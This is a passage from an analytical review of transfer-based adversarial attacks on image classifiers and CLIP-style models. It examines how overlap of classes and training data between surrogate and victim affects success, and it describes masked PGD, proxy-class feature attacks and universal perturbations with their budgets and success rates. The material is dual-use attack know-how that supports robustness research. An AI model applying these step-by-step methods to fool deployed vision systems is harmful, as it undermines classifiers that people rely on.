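Results varied more from run to run when the models shared fewer classes. Some of this increase probably comes from how Richards and colleagues measured success. Their score is an average over the shared classes, so unusually easy and hard classes partly cancel out when there are five, but the whole score depends on a single class when only one is shared.

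Suppose the drop in accuracy varies between classes with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the shared classes differ between runs, scores based on one class will also have a standard deviation of about 15 points, while scores averaged over five independently varying classes will have a standard deviation of about 7. Scores would therefore vary more when fewer classes are shared, even if attacks transferred just as predictably to each class.

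The variation still matters to an attacker, who faces one victim and cannot average over many. If the attacker wants to disguise only one class, the relevant uncertainty is the one for that class. For a defender, the variation means that one failed attack from a surrogate that shares few classes with the victim is weak evidence of safety.

Richards and colleagues state that no theory covers adversarial attacks combined with this kind of mismatch. They therefore had no prediction to check the variance or the correlations against, and the explanations above came after the results.

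### A budget of 0.3

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is about 77/255. This matches the largest budget Alecci and colleagues allowed and is almost ten times the common limit of 8/255. Wang and colleagues consider even 16/255 permissive.

Richards and colleagues do not report how they scaled the pixels, which makes a large difference to what their budget of 0.3 means. If the values run from -1 to 1, the budget is about 38/255. If the researchers first divided the values by their standard deviation, which is roughly a quarter of the brightness range for CIFAR photographs, it is about 19/255. A budget of 0.3 is common for MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues used it with values from 0 to 1. MNIST's handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white, and the same budget does much more damage to a photograph.

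On that scale, an attack can raise a dark pixel and lower a bright one by 0.3 each, so it can remove any difference in brightness of up to 0.6. It could turn most of a typical photograph into flat grey. A victim that mislabels such an image may share no weakness with the surrogate, because there may be little left to recognise.

The experiment also has no random-noise control like the one in the medical study, where shuffled perturbations caused noticeable damage at about a tenth of this budget.

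In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four commercial image-recognition services. One test used no gradients. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled their surrogate. The services misclassified between 16.5% (Amazon) and 39.1% (Google) of the resulting images. The surrogate helped to select these perturbations, so they were not pure noise, but they were only a third of the size that Richards and colleagues allowed.

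### Accuracy drop on changing classes

A large budget also causes trouble for the correlations. If attacks reduce almost every victim to a similar low accuracy, the drop mostly reflects how accurate the victim was beforehand. Consider two imaginary CIFAR-10 victims, one of which shares only "truck" with its surrogate and the other only "cat":

| | Shares "truck" | Shares "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images of the shared class | 95% | 70% |
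| Accuracy on perturbed images | 10% | 10% |
| Drop in accuracy | 85 points | 60 points |

The attack leaves both victims with the same accuracy, but it appears more successful on trucks because trucks are easier to recognise. In the real experiment, changing the class overlap also changes the test classes, so a correlation between overlap and the drop in accuracy can come partly from differences in how hard the test images are. Testing every setting on the same few classes, which both models would always learn, would avoid this.

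This problem affects the correlations with data overlap less. Changing which images the two models share does not require changing the test classes and should have little effect on the victim's clean accuracy. So the correlations of 0.81 and 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet are probably the most reliable numbers in the study. They are consistent with the medical experiments, in which sharing training images also helped attacks between models with the same classes.

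A linear correlation also describes these results poorly because some of the relations are curved. Suppose success is 30 points at 20% overlap, 50 at 40%, 55 at 60%, 50 at 80% and 30 at 100%. The correlation is 0, even though success depends on overlap. A small correlation such as 0.22, or one of the weak negative ones, could therefore come from a strong relation that changes direction.

Sharing training images helped the attacker on the two datasets with many classes. Sharing classes probably helped on the two with few, though an unknown part of that effect comes from changes in the test set. An attacker or defender cannot assume that the relation found on one dataset holds on another. The study gives little reason to think that extra overlap ever makes a surrogate worse, and it does not show how often attacks would transfer across different classes at a budget of 8/255.

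### Adversarial training with different classes

Richards and colleagues also repeated the experiment with adversarially trained models. As class overlap fell, these victims did up to 5.9 percentage points worse under attack. The researchers suggest that the victims overfit. The perturbations used in training push images towards the victim's own classes, and the victim may learn to resist only these. An attack from a surrogate with other classes pushes images in directions that the training did not cover.

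The result is surprising because unfamiliar classes should make the attack harder. But 5.9 points is the largest difference among several settings, and results vary most in the settings with few shared classes. The paper also does not give the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. If the victims were trained against perturbations of 8/255, we should not expect them to withstand perturbations several times as large.

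Classifiers can overfit to familiar attacks even when the surrogate and victim have the same classes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* reports on five detectors trained on adversarial examples from FGSM, a one-step attack. After this training, FGSM fooled them at most 1.4% of the time, but PGD still fooled them between 7.9% and 72.0% of the time, even though the pictures came from the same collection and the attack used the same architecture as the victim.

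The same detectors did worse when the pictures came from a different collection. For attacks computed on the victim's own architecture, FGSM training cut the average attack success rate from 85.7% to 31.5% on the familiar collection but raised it from 53.0% to 66.1% on the unfamiliar one. Seven of the nine training recipes in the paper's main comparison raised attack success on the unfamiliar collection. The researchers, like Richards and colleagues, think the models had overfitted to the perturbations in their training data.

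Another possible reason is that FGSM training may have shifted the detectors' scores relative to a fixed threshold. The attack success rate counts every attacked picture that ends up on the wrong side of that threshold, so a shift would produce more errors without making the ranking of real and fake faces any easier to disrupt. On clean pictures from the unfamiliar collection, FGSM training improved that ranking, raising AUC from 79.8% to 82.5%. Since both collections use the same two labels, the experiment can support overfitting in general but not the particular explanation that involves classes.

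The surrogate could also be the cause, because Richards and colleagues hardened both models. Attacks from an adversarially trained surrogate often transfer better than attacks from an ordinary one. *Defense That Attacks* found this on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and Mądry and colleagues found a large difference of the same kind on CIFAR-10. So a hardened victim may lose accuracy because the attack is stronger, rather than because of a flaw in its own training.

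The degree of hardening seems to matter less. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* used ten defended CIFAR-10 models as surrogates, one from each tenth of a robustness ranking. The correlations between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks lay between -0.5 and 0.5. The paper concludes that the two are unrelated, but with only ten models, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.5 where none exists or make a real correlation show up as 0.

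Hardening only the victim and keeping an ordinary surrogate would separate these explanations. If performance still got worse as class overlap fell, the victim's training would be the likely cause. For now, the result is a good reason to test hardened models against surrogates with other classes, but not to abandon adversarial training.

### Masked PGD

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's classes could try to avoid relying on any one of them. Richards and colleagues designed a version of PGD, called masked PGD, that does this by repeatedly hiding some of the surrogate's classes. Each step works as follows:

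1. Choose a random selection of the surrogate's classes to hide.
2. Compute the input gradient as if the surrogate had only the remaining classes.
3. Repeat this with 100 different random selections.
4. Combine the 100 gradients and move the image one step, within the usual budget.

The attack takes 250 of these steps, so it computes 25,000 gradients for each image, 25 times as many as the ordinary 1,000-step attack.

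Suppose the surrogate gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 70% for "cat", 25% for "dog", 4% for "truck" and 1% for "ship". By the formula above, "dog" receives 25/30 of the push towards wrong classes, or 83%. If a mask hides "dog", the probabilities for "cat", "truck" and "ship" become about 93%, 5% and 1%, and 80% of the push now goes towards "truck". The push away from "cat" is common to all the masks, and a victim that shares only that class with the surrogate should still respond to it.

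With masked PGD, success rose with overlap, as the researchers had expected it to with the ordinary attack. They conclude that an attacker can use masked PGD to estimate a lower bound on success. The attacker would train a second model to stand in for the victim, with little overlap with the surrogate, and measure how often the attack fools it. If success never falls as overlap increases, a real victim with more overlap should be at least as easy to fool.

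This bound is useful but not guaranteed, because it assumes that the real victim shares at least as much with the surrogate as the stand-in did, which the attacker doesn't know. It also assumes that the stand-in and the real victim are alike in other respects, such as architecture, which changed the results considerably in the medical experiments and in the two-class tests by Alecci and colleagues. Since results vary most when few classes overlap, the attacker would need to train several stand-ins to get a reliable estimate.

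Hiding classes might also not be the main reason for the improvement. Masked PGD averages gradients over 100 masks, and averaging alone could provide some of the benefit by stopping the perturbation from fitting one surrogate too closely. OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, also averages many gradients but hides no classes. A fair comparison would give another averaging method the same 25,000 gradients.

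The ordinary attack may also have been a weak baseline, because 1,000 steps let it adapt closely to the surrogate. Mao and colleagues found that, with ResNet surrogates, one-step FGSM fooled commercial services about 7 percentage points more often than PGD. They suggest that attacks transfer less well when they use too much information about the surrogate. Some of the ordinary attack's irregular results could come from this close adaptation rather than from the mismatch in classes.

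Richards and colleagues also ran the experiment on full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but they covered only part of the grid and ran each setting once. Since their other results varied between runs, these trials show that the experiment is possible at that scale but provide little evidence on whether the pattern holds there.

### Victims with many more classes

Richards and colleagues gave the surrogate and victim the same number of classes, so the shared classes made up the same fraction of each model's list. Real attackers may face a victim with many more classes than the surrogate. Mao and colleagues trained surrogates on ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 pictures each, and used them to attack services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. The services could recognise almost all of the surrogates' classes, but those classes were a tiny share of the labels the services could return.

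When the surrogate and victim use different labels, it is harder to decide whether an attack has worked. A service may call a baseball "sport" or "sphere", and neither answer is wrong. Mao and colleagues looked at each service's answers to clean pictures and listed by hand the labels that counted as correct for each of the ten classes. They counted an attack as a success if none of these labels appeared above a confidence threshold, which they set at 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two services.

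The table reports averages over all attacks and settings tested with ResNet surrogates. The last column shows how often a service returned the same wrong class as the surrogate, which is close to a targeted success rate.

| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong class returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

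A service can return several labels at once, so it may give both the correct label and the attacker's. Alibaba's second figure can therefore be higher than its first. As Mao and colleagues warn, the rates should not be used to rank the services, because the rates depend on ten classes and on the hand-made lists.

These averages include attacks designed to make very small changes, so they understate what a careful attacker could do. They also include some errors that the services would have made on clean images. Still, the experiment shows that transfer attacks can sometimes work on a victim with a different and much longer list of classes.

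One result from Mao and colleagues supports the view that more class overlap is not always better. Some of their surrogates started from weights trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes before specialising in ten. This broader training made the surrogates about 5 percentage points more accurate. Attacks built on them made the services stop returning the correct label about 2 points less often, but return the surrogate's wrong class about 2 points more often. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that the similarity of two models is not a single quantity. In their explanation, an untargeted attack depends on exactly where the models' boundaries around a class lie, whereas a targeted attack depends on whether both models associate similar features with the wrong class.

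That could matter for class overlap too, because Richards and colleagues measured only untargeted success. Having the same wrong classes in both models might matter more to an attacker who wants the victim to predict one of them. But the differences in the commercial experiment were small, and pretraining changes much more about a surrogate than the number of classes it was trained on.

### Later research on partial overlap

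Nobody seems to have repeated the grid of class and data overlap. Alecci and colleagues ran the most similar later experiment, but they always trained surrogates and victims on the same two classes. They warn that their conclusions may not extend to tasks with more classes.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internal details the attacker cannot see. They sorted the attacks by how much the attacker's data overlap with the victim's and by whether the attacker has enough data to train a good model. They found no attacks that assume plenty of data but only partial overlap, a situation they consider perhaps the most realistic. An attacker can usually download many loosely related pictures but can rarely draw from the victim's private collection.

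This gap depends partly on how Suya and colleagues classify attacks in their review. They place masked PGD among attacks that start from a trained surrogate and little or no data, because the attack itself needs no further images. But Richards and colleagues trained their surrogates on half of a dataset, which is a lot of partly overlapping data by most standards. The category of attacks that use a lot of partly overlapping data is nearly empty, but not quite as empty as Suya and colleagues suggest.

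The review also oversimplifies the earlier result. It cites the masked PGD experiments as evidence that removing a high overlap can greatly reduce attack success. The results for class overlap on Fashion-MNIST and data overlap on CIFAR-100 fit this claim, but on CIFAR-10 attack success tended to rise as the models shared fewer images.

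## Can attacks transfer when no classes are shared?

An ordinary targeted attack cannot aim for a label the surrogate lacks. The attacker can instead aim for a related class that the surrogate has, or accept any wrong label and disrupt the features the surrogate computes from the image. Both approaches can fool victim models that share no classes with the surrogate, but success rates range from about 2% to over 90%. In several experiments, the two models also have more in common than the headline results suggest.

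### Shared classes, separate images

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used two datasets built from ImageNet that shared no images but had ten of their 15 broad classes in common. Each broad class combined several related ImageNet classes, which were different in the two datasets. For example, "bird" meant bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies in one dataset, and house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels in the other.

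With a budget of 16/255, the paper's best attack made a victim trained on the second dataset give the chosen label 63.1% of the time when the surrogate was trained on the first dataset, and 78.5% of the time when the surrogate was trained on the victim's own dataset. With the datasets swapped, the rates were 56.2% and 77.8%. Training the surrogate on separate images therefore lowered the success rate by 15 to 22 percentage points.

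When the surrogate was trained on different images, the targeted success rate of a standard attack called TMIM against the first of these victims fell from 21.4% to 11.7%. But the attack caused slightly more errors overall, 37.8% compared with 33.5%.

Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked the same victim using a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet, which includes all of the victim's training images. Its targeted attacks succeeded at most 45.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the surrogate that shared none of those images. The ImageNet surrogate had learned 1,000 narrow classes, while the other had learned 15 broad ones like the victim's. Whether two models' classes are similarly broad can therefore matter more than whether the models were trained on the same images.

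### Borrowing a proxy class

These attacks only aimed for labels that both models knew. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, then removed the shared classes as well. Their method works as follows:

1. Send the victim clean images from each of the surrogate's classes and record the labels it returns.
2. Collect the answers in a class correspondence matrix, which gives the share of images from each surrogate class that the victim assigns to each of its own classes.
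3. Look up the label the victim should output, and find a surrogate class whose images often receive that label. This is the proxy class.
4. Perturb a new picture so that the surrogate takes it for the proxy class, then send it to the victim.

For example, a victim model that has a snake class but no lizard class must still give a lizard some label, often "snake". An attacker whose surrogate has a lizard class can then add lizard features to a picture of a monkey, hoping that the victim will label it a snake.

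Building the matrix requires querying the victim, so this is not a pure transfer attack. But the attacker only needs to send clean images and see the top label for each. The matrices also looked similar across victim architectures, so an attacker might not need to rebuild one when the victim changes. An attacker could guess many of the pairs, such as house cats and big cats, without any queries.

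The number of queries could still be large. In their biggest experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues built the matrix from the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They did not test how few images would be enough.

### Output layer or intermediate features

The researchers compared two ways of pushing an image towards the proxy class. One, the targeted momentum iterative method (TMIM), lowers the cross-entropy loss for the proxy class at the surrogate's output layer. Like PGD, it takes small signed steps, but it combines each gradient with the earlier ones so that the direction changes less between steps.

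The feature distribution attack (FDA) works on intermediate layers instead. Each layer of a network turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called features. Before the attack, the attacker trains a small auxiliary network at each of several chosen layers to estimate, from the features there, the probability that the image belongs to the proxy class. FDA then looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

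$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell}\left[\,p_\ell(c \mid x+\delta) + \eta\,\frac{\lVert f_\ell(x+\delta)-f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of chosen layers, $f_\ell(x)$ the features at layer $\ell$, $p_\ell$ the auxiliary network's estimate, $c$ the proxy class and $\eta$ a small weight. The first term makes the features resemble those of the proxy class, and the second moves them away from the features of the original image.

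FDA may suit this problem better because the surrogate's output layer separates classes that the victim doesn't have. Intermediate features, such as textures and parts of objects, are more likely to be useful to both models. The 2020 experiments are consistent with this. Adding an output-layer loss to FDA helped slightly when both models had 15 broad classes, but it lowered targeted success from 45.5% to 36.3% when the surrogate had 1,000 classes and the victim had 15.

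### Two ways to divide ImageNet

For the main experiments, Inkawhich and colleagues made 30 broad classes from five ImageNet classes each. "Big cat", for example, combined cougars, lynxes, snow leopards, jaguars and tigers. They trained the surrogates on 15 classes and the victims on the other 15, using two different splits. Test 1 separated related classes, with house cats for the surrogates and big cats for the victims. Test 2 kept more of the related classes together, so the surrogates learned all four groups of dogs while the victims learned both groups of cats.

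Each attack used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 surrogate together, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The six victims had different architectures, some from other families than the surrogates. The attacks started only from images that the victim had labelled correctly, about 3,300 for each pair of classes. The table gives averages over the six victims for about half of the pairs.

| Test | Label sought | Proxy class | TMIM, targeted success | FDA, targeted success | FDA, any wrong label |
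|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| 1 | Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% | 69.8% |
| 1 | Big cat | House cat | 11.3% | 54.1% | 74.1% |
| 1 | Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| 1 | Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% | 45.9% |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% | 59.9% |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% | 55.7% |
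| 2 | Spider | Beetle | 5.0% | 27.8% | 50.7% |
| 2 | House cat | Spaniel | 5.1% | 22.5% | 59.7% |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Boat | 3.0% | 6.3% | 48.0% |

FDA had a higher targeted success rate than TMIM for 20 of the 21 pairs tested. Its highest rate was 69.2%, for dogs, but the researchers counted a prediction of either of the victim's two dog classes as a success.

FDA's targeted success rate averaged 32.5% over the 11 pairs in Test 1 and 21.1% over the ten pairs in Test 2. Inkawhich and colleagues think the victims in Test 2 shared fewer features with the surrogates because their classes were less closely related. The medians were closer, at about 25% and 20%, so most of the gap comes from the best pairs. Two pairs appeared in both tests (large vehicle through boat, and clothing through musical instrument), and both did poorly each time. The second split may therefore have lowered the average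 mainly by removing the best proxies, rather than by making every attack harder.

### Why a strong correspondence is not enough

All 21 pairs were among the strongest in a victim's correspondence matrix, yet their targeted success rates ranged from 2.1% to 69.2%. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong correspondence isn't sufficient for transfer. They also suspect that it is necessary, but they tested no weakly related pairs.

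An attack through a proxy class can cause many errors and still fail to push images towards the target class. In Test 1, with boats as the proxy for large vehicles, the victims mislabelled 59.9% of the perturbed images but classified only 2.1% as large vehicles.

The way the matrix works may explain some of this. A victim with 15 classes must give every boat one of those labels, and it may choose "large vehicle" because "monkey" and "clothing" fit even worse. The matrix records how the victim labels a complete, clean picture of a boat, whereas an attack works only if a few boat features added to a picture of a snake outweigh what is left of the snake.

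A proxy may also work better in one direction than the other. Targeted attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time when beetle was the proxy for spider, but 5.7% of the time when spider was the proxy for beetle. The two results come from different tests with different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Success also depended on the starting picture. When the attack aimed for "snake" through "lizard", it succeeded on 84% of pictures of monkeys but 32% of pictures of clothing. For "beetle" through "insect", success ranged from 51% on pictures of terriers to 16% on pictures of fungi. An attacker who can choose the picture could therefore do much better than the averages in the table, while one who has to disguise a particular picture could do much worse.

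Even a mediocre proxy can help an attacker who can also query the victim while computing the perturbation. With "monkey" as the proxy for "mustelid" (the family of weasels and otters), FDA alone succeeded 24% of the time. After 500 queries, a query-based attack succeeded 12% of the time on its own and 61% of the time when it started from FDA's perturbation.

### From objects to scenes

Both tests split a single dataset between surrogates and victims, so their photographs were collected in the same way. Inkawhich and colleagues also used surrogates trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, most of which are objects, to attack three victims trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. The budget was again 16/255.

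FDA's targeted success averaged 26.4% over the 12 pairs of different classes and 43.7% over eight pairs in which both datasets had the same class. Success varied widely within each group. When FDA targeted ImageNet's "mountain tent", the victims predicted "campsite" 59.5% of the time, and when it targeted "four-poster", they predicted "bedchamber" 55.3% of the time. But targeting "geyser" produced "hot spring" only 6.6% of the time. Where the datasets shared the class, success was 80.8% for shoe shops but 20.9% for barns.

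At least 75% of FDA's perturbed images received some wrong label, whichever pair the attack used. This is probably partly because the victims were fragile. TMIM caused errors on 53% to 64% of images with these victims, about twice its rate on the 15-class victims. With 365 classes, many of them similar scenes, a small perturbation may be enough to change a victim's prediction.

### Attacks that accept any wrong label

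An untargeted attack needs no proxy class. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer, Khan and colleagues trained a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbed version, to fool a fixed surrogate. Once trained, the generator can perturb any image in a single pass, without computing more gradients.

Naseer and colleagues report that generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images can fool ImageNet classifiers about 99% of the time. In the experiments with such high success rates, both the surrogates and the victims had been trained on ImageNet, and only the generator's training images came from elsewhere, so these results don't show transfer between unrelated models. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues also describes this attack as going from paintings or cartoons to ImageNet, which leaves out the surrogate's training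 data.

A stricter experiment in the same paper used ChexNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, as the surrogate. The table gives the share of ImageNet images for which the perturbation changed the victim model's prediction.

| Perturbation | Budget | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10/255 | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 10/255 | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
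| Generator trained on comics | 10/255 | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 32/255 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 39.9% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 32/255 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| Generator trained on comics | 32/255 | 87.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

At a perturbation budget of 10/255, the attack that used only X-rays beat random noise by less than four percentage points on two of the three victims. The success rates of about 88% and 72% that the paper's conclusion gives for this kind of attack come from a budget of 32/255, at which noise alone changed 40% to 61% of the answers. These results do show transfer from X-rays to photographs, but it is weak at the smaller budget. If ChexNet was pre-trained on ImageNet, even this surrogate shared some training data with its victims.

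Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, called this cross-domain transfer "moderate" and tried the opposite direction, from ImageNet surrogates to victims trained for other tasks. They trained a generator to make the surrogate's intermediate features for the perturbed image as different as possible from those for the clean image, which requires no class labels. In one variant, they randomly varied the pixel normalisation during training to imitate the statistics of other datasets.

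With a VGG-16 surrogate and a budget of 10/255, this variant lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 52.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.3% to 20.8% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell much less on house-number digits, from 96.0% to 88.0%. The dissimilarity between digits and ImageNet's objects can't fully explain the smaller drop, because accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, also fell only from 77.6% to 67.6%.

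Another variant cut the average accuracy of classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft types from 90.9% to 40.7% with a VGG-16 surrogate and to 20.8% with a DenseNet-169. *NAT* (2025) reports that its own attack left 40.9% accuracy on the same three tasks, compared with 50.9% for the basic version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues. The choice of surrogate can therefore matter as much as a newer method. With a budget of forty queries, the *NAT* attack left 12.4%.

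Victims like these may also share ImageNet pre-training with the surrogate. In *CDTA*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) avoided this by training 16 victims from scratch, four for each of four tasks. They trained their surrogate on ImageNet without labels, teaching it to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. The attack then disrupted the surrogate's features at several layers, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

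They also tried the attack with two other surrogates, an ordinary ImageNet classifier and a network trained by a standard label-free method. These are the average success rates over the four victims for each task:

| Victims' task | Standard label-free surrogate | ImageNet classifier | New label-free surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 40.9% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Comic books | 26.1% | 66.6% | 83.8% |
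| Birds | 17.8% | 64.8% | 81.6% |
| Flowers | 6.7% | 11.3% | 27.8% |

Attacks can therefore transfer to victims whose weights were never trained on the surrogate's dataset. Comic-book classifiers were easier to attack than bird or flower classifiers, so attacks don't always get weaker as the images look less like ImageNet's. The tasks ranked in the same order of vulnerability with all three surrogates, which suggests that much of the difference lies in the victims. The food classifiers may just have been fragile in general, but the study has no random-noise comparison to test this.

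### Models trained on the web

Many newer image models have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, for example, learns from pictures and captions collected from the web, and represents each picture or text as a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify a picture, the user supplies class names, and CLIP picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. Whether two such models share classes therefore depends on the names users supply, but their training data can still overlap.

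Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a single perturbation that they could add to any image to fool CLIP models. They drew on a pool of 64 surrogates, choosing 16 at each step and favouring those that the perturbation fooled least. They then tested it on nine CLIP models from outside the pool, with a budget of 12/255. It removed 75.6% of the victims' accuracy, averaged over eight datasets, compared with 48.4% for a perturbation computed on one surrogate. (A loss of 75.6% here means that accuracy would fall from, say, 80% to about 20%.)

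The same perturbation also lowered the scores of four models that caption images or answer questions about them, by between 4.0% and 67.3% depending on the model and dataset. Unlike CLIP, these models are trained to produce text, but they use the same kind of image encoder.

The surrogates and victims were different models, but some shared training data. One victim and one of the surrogates that the attack chose most often were both trained on MetaCLIP, a large web dataset. Adding surrogates to the pool also added training datasets, so some of the improvement from one surrogate to 64 may have come from covering more of the victims' data. Huang and colleagues found that training data also affects what the perturbations look like. For example, CLIP models trained on remote-sensing images produced patterns that resembled such images.

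Researchers usually cannot establish that two models of this size share no training images. OpenAI released five of the nine victims but has not published their training data. A private company that trains on web data may well have used pictures that are also in an attacker's public dataset. Even when both collections are public, comparing files would miss some copies, because the same photograph can appear on many websites in different sizes and crops. To rule out shared images, researchers would have to train both models themselves on collections from which they had removed near-duplicates.

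Shared web data doesn't guarantee transfer either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked systems that answer questions about pictures, using CLIP as the surrogate and a budget of 4/255. PGD succeeded 35.0% of the time when the system used CLIP itself, but at most 0.6% when it used one of three adversarially trained versions of CLIP. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) found that ALIGN, another model trained on pictures and text, has some resistance to images perturbed against CLIP, even without adversarial training. Both results are compatible with X-Transfer's success, since X-Transfer had a pool of 64 surrogates and three times the budget of the attack on the question-answering systems.

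## How could a mismatch in training distribution weaken transfer?

A classifier's input gradient depends on what the classifier has learned, so training the surrogate on different data could turn its gradient away from the victim's. The attack would then use much of its perturbation budget on changes that barely affect the victim. In experiments, surrogates trained on altered data usually do have gradients less similar to the victim's. The link between gradient similarity and transfer is less certain, because some surrogates transfer worse even though their gradients are closer to the victim's, and the smoothness of the surrogate's loss can matter just as much.

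### One step along the surrogate's gradient

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found that attacks transfer better when the two models' gradients are more closely aligned. The linear approximation of the loss shows how much the alignment matters. Let $g_F$ and $g_G$ be the input gradients of a surrogate $F$ and a victim $G$ at the same image. The sums are simplest if the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation (the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The step of length $\varepsilon$ that raises the surrogate's loss fastest is

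$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_F}{\lVert g_F\rVert},$$

and it raises the victim's loss by about

$$\delta\cdot g_G = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_G\rVert\,\frac{g_F\cdot g_G}{\lVert g_F\rVert\,\lVert g_G\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_G\rVert\,S,$$

where $S$ is the gradient similarity. An attacker who had the victim's own gradient would get $S = 1$ and a gain of $\varepsilon\lVert g_G\rVert$. So $S$ is the fraction of the direct attack's gain that is left after transfer.

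*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports an average similarity of 0.141 between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 victim, both trained normally on CIFAR-10. A transferred step therefore achieves about 14% of the direct gain. This similarity is well above chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions the cosine between a random direction and a fixed gradient averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018.

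A surrogate trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training pictures into one another, had a similarity of only 0.036 to the same victim. The table shows what these figures imply if the direct attack raises the victim's loss by 1.

| Direction of the step | Similarity | Change in victim's loss | Budget needed to match the direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own gradient | 1 | +1.00 | 1 times |
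| Ordinary surrogate's gradient | 0.141 | +0.14 | 7 times |
| CutMix surrogate's gradient | 0.036 | +0.04 | 28 times |
| Typical random direction | ±0.018 | ±0.02 | 55 times, if the sign is right |

Fourteen percent can be enough, because a direct attack on an undefended model usually needs far less than the standard budget. PGD examples crafted on the ordinary surrogate fooled this victim model 71.4% of the time at 8/255.

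The calculation only approximates what PGD does. PGD uses the signs of the gradient's entries, so the cosine is not exactly the fraction that transfers. It also takes many steps, and the gradients change between steps. The next term in the approximation depends on the curvature of the victim's loss and is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\varepsilon^2$ in size, where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature in any direction.

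### How training data could turn the gradient

A linear classifier shows how a shift in training distribution could weaken transfer. Suppose it separates waterbirds from land birds using two features, the bird's shape and the amount of water in the background. The input gradient of a linear classifier lies along its weights, so the similarity between two such classifiers' gradients depends only on the angle between their weights.

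Suppose the victim learned from photographs in which waterbirds nearly always appear on water, and gives shape and background a weight of 1 each. A surrogate trained on photographs with unrelated backgrounds would use only shape, with weights of 1 and 0, and its cosine similarity to the victim would be 0.71. A surrogate trained on photographs in which most waterbirds stand in woods and most land birds stand by water might learn weights of 1 and -1, and its similarity would be 0. To disguise a waterbird from the second surrogate, the attack makes the shape less typical and adds water. The change in shape lowers the victim's score, but the water raises it by the same amount, so the score doesn't change.

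Some shifts would leave the gradient unchanged. If the surrogate's training photographs were all a little brighter, a linear classifier could learn the same weights with a different threshold, and the similarity between its gradient and the target's would still be 1. A shift matters when it changes which features predict the label, and the distance between the two distributions doesn't measure that.

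*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* hypothesizes more generally that if a surrogate's training distribution is far enough from the victim's, its gradients are likely to be less similar to the victim's, on average, than those of a surrogate trained on the victim's distribution. The paper offers an intuition for this but no proof, and exceptions could be explained away by saying that the distributions weren't far enough apart. It first applies the hypothesis to adversarial training, because many researchers think that perturbed images lie outside the region that natural images occupy.

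### What the theory guarantees

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on how often attacks transfer, and later work often cites it as the theoretical basis for gradient similarity. For a targeted attack with an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the probability of transfer is at least

$$(1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)+c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2S}.$$

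Here $1-\alpha$ is the attack's success rate on the surrogate, $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the two models' error rates on clean images, and $S$ is now the smallest gradient similarity over all inputs and labels. $c_F$ and $c_G$ combine losses, gradient norms and curvature. Their negatives roughly measure how far an image must move along each model's gradient to reach the target label.

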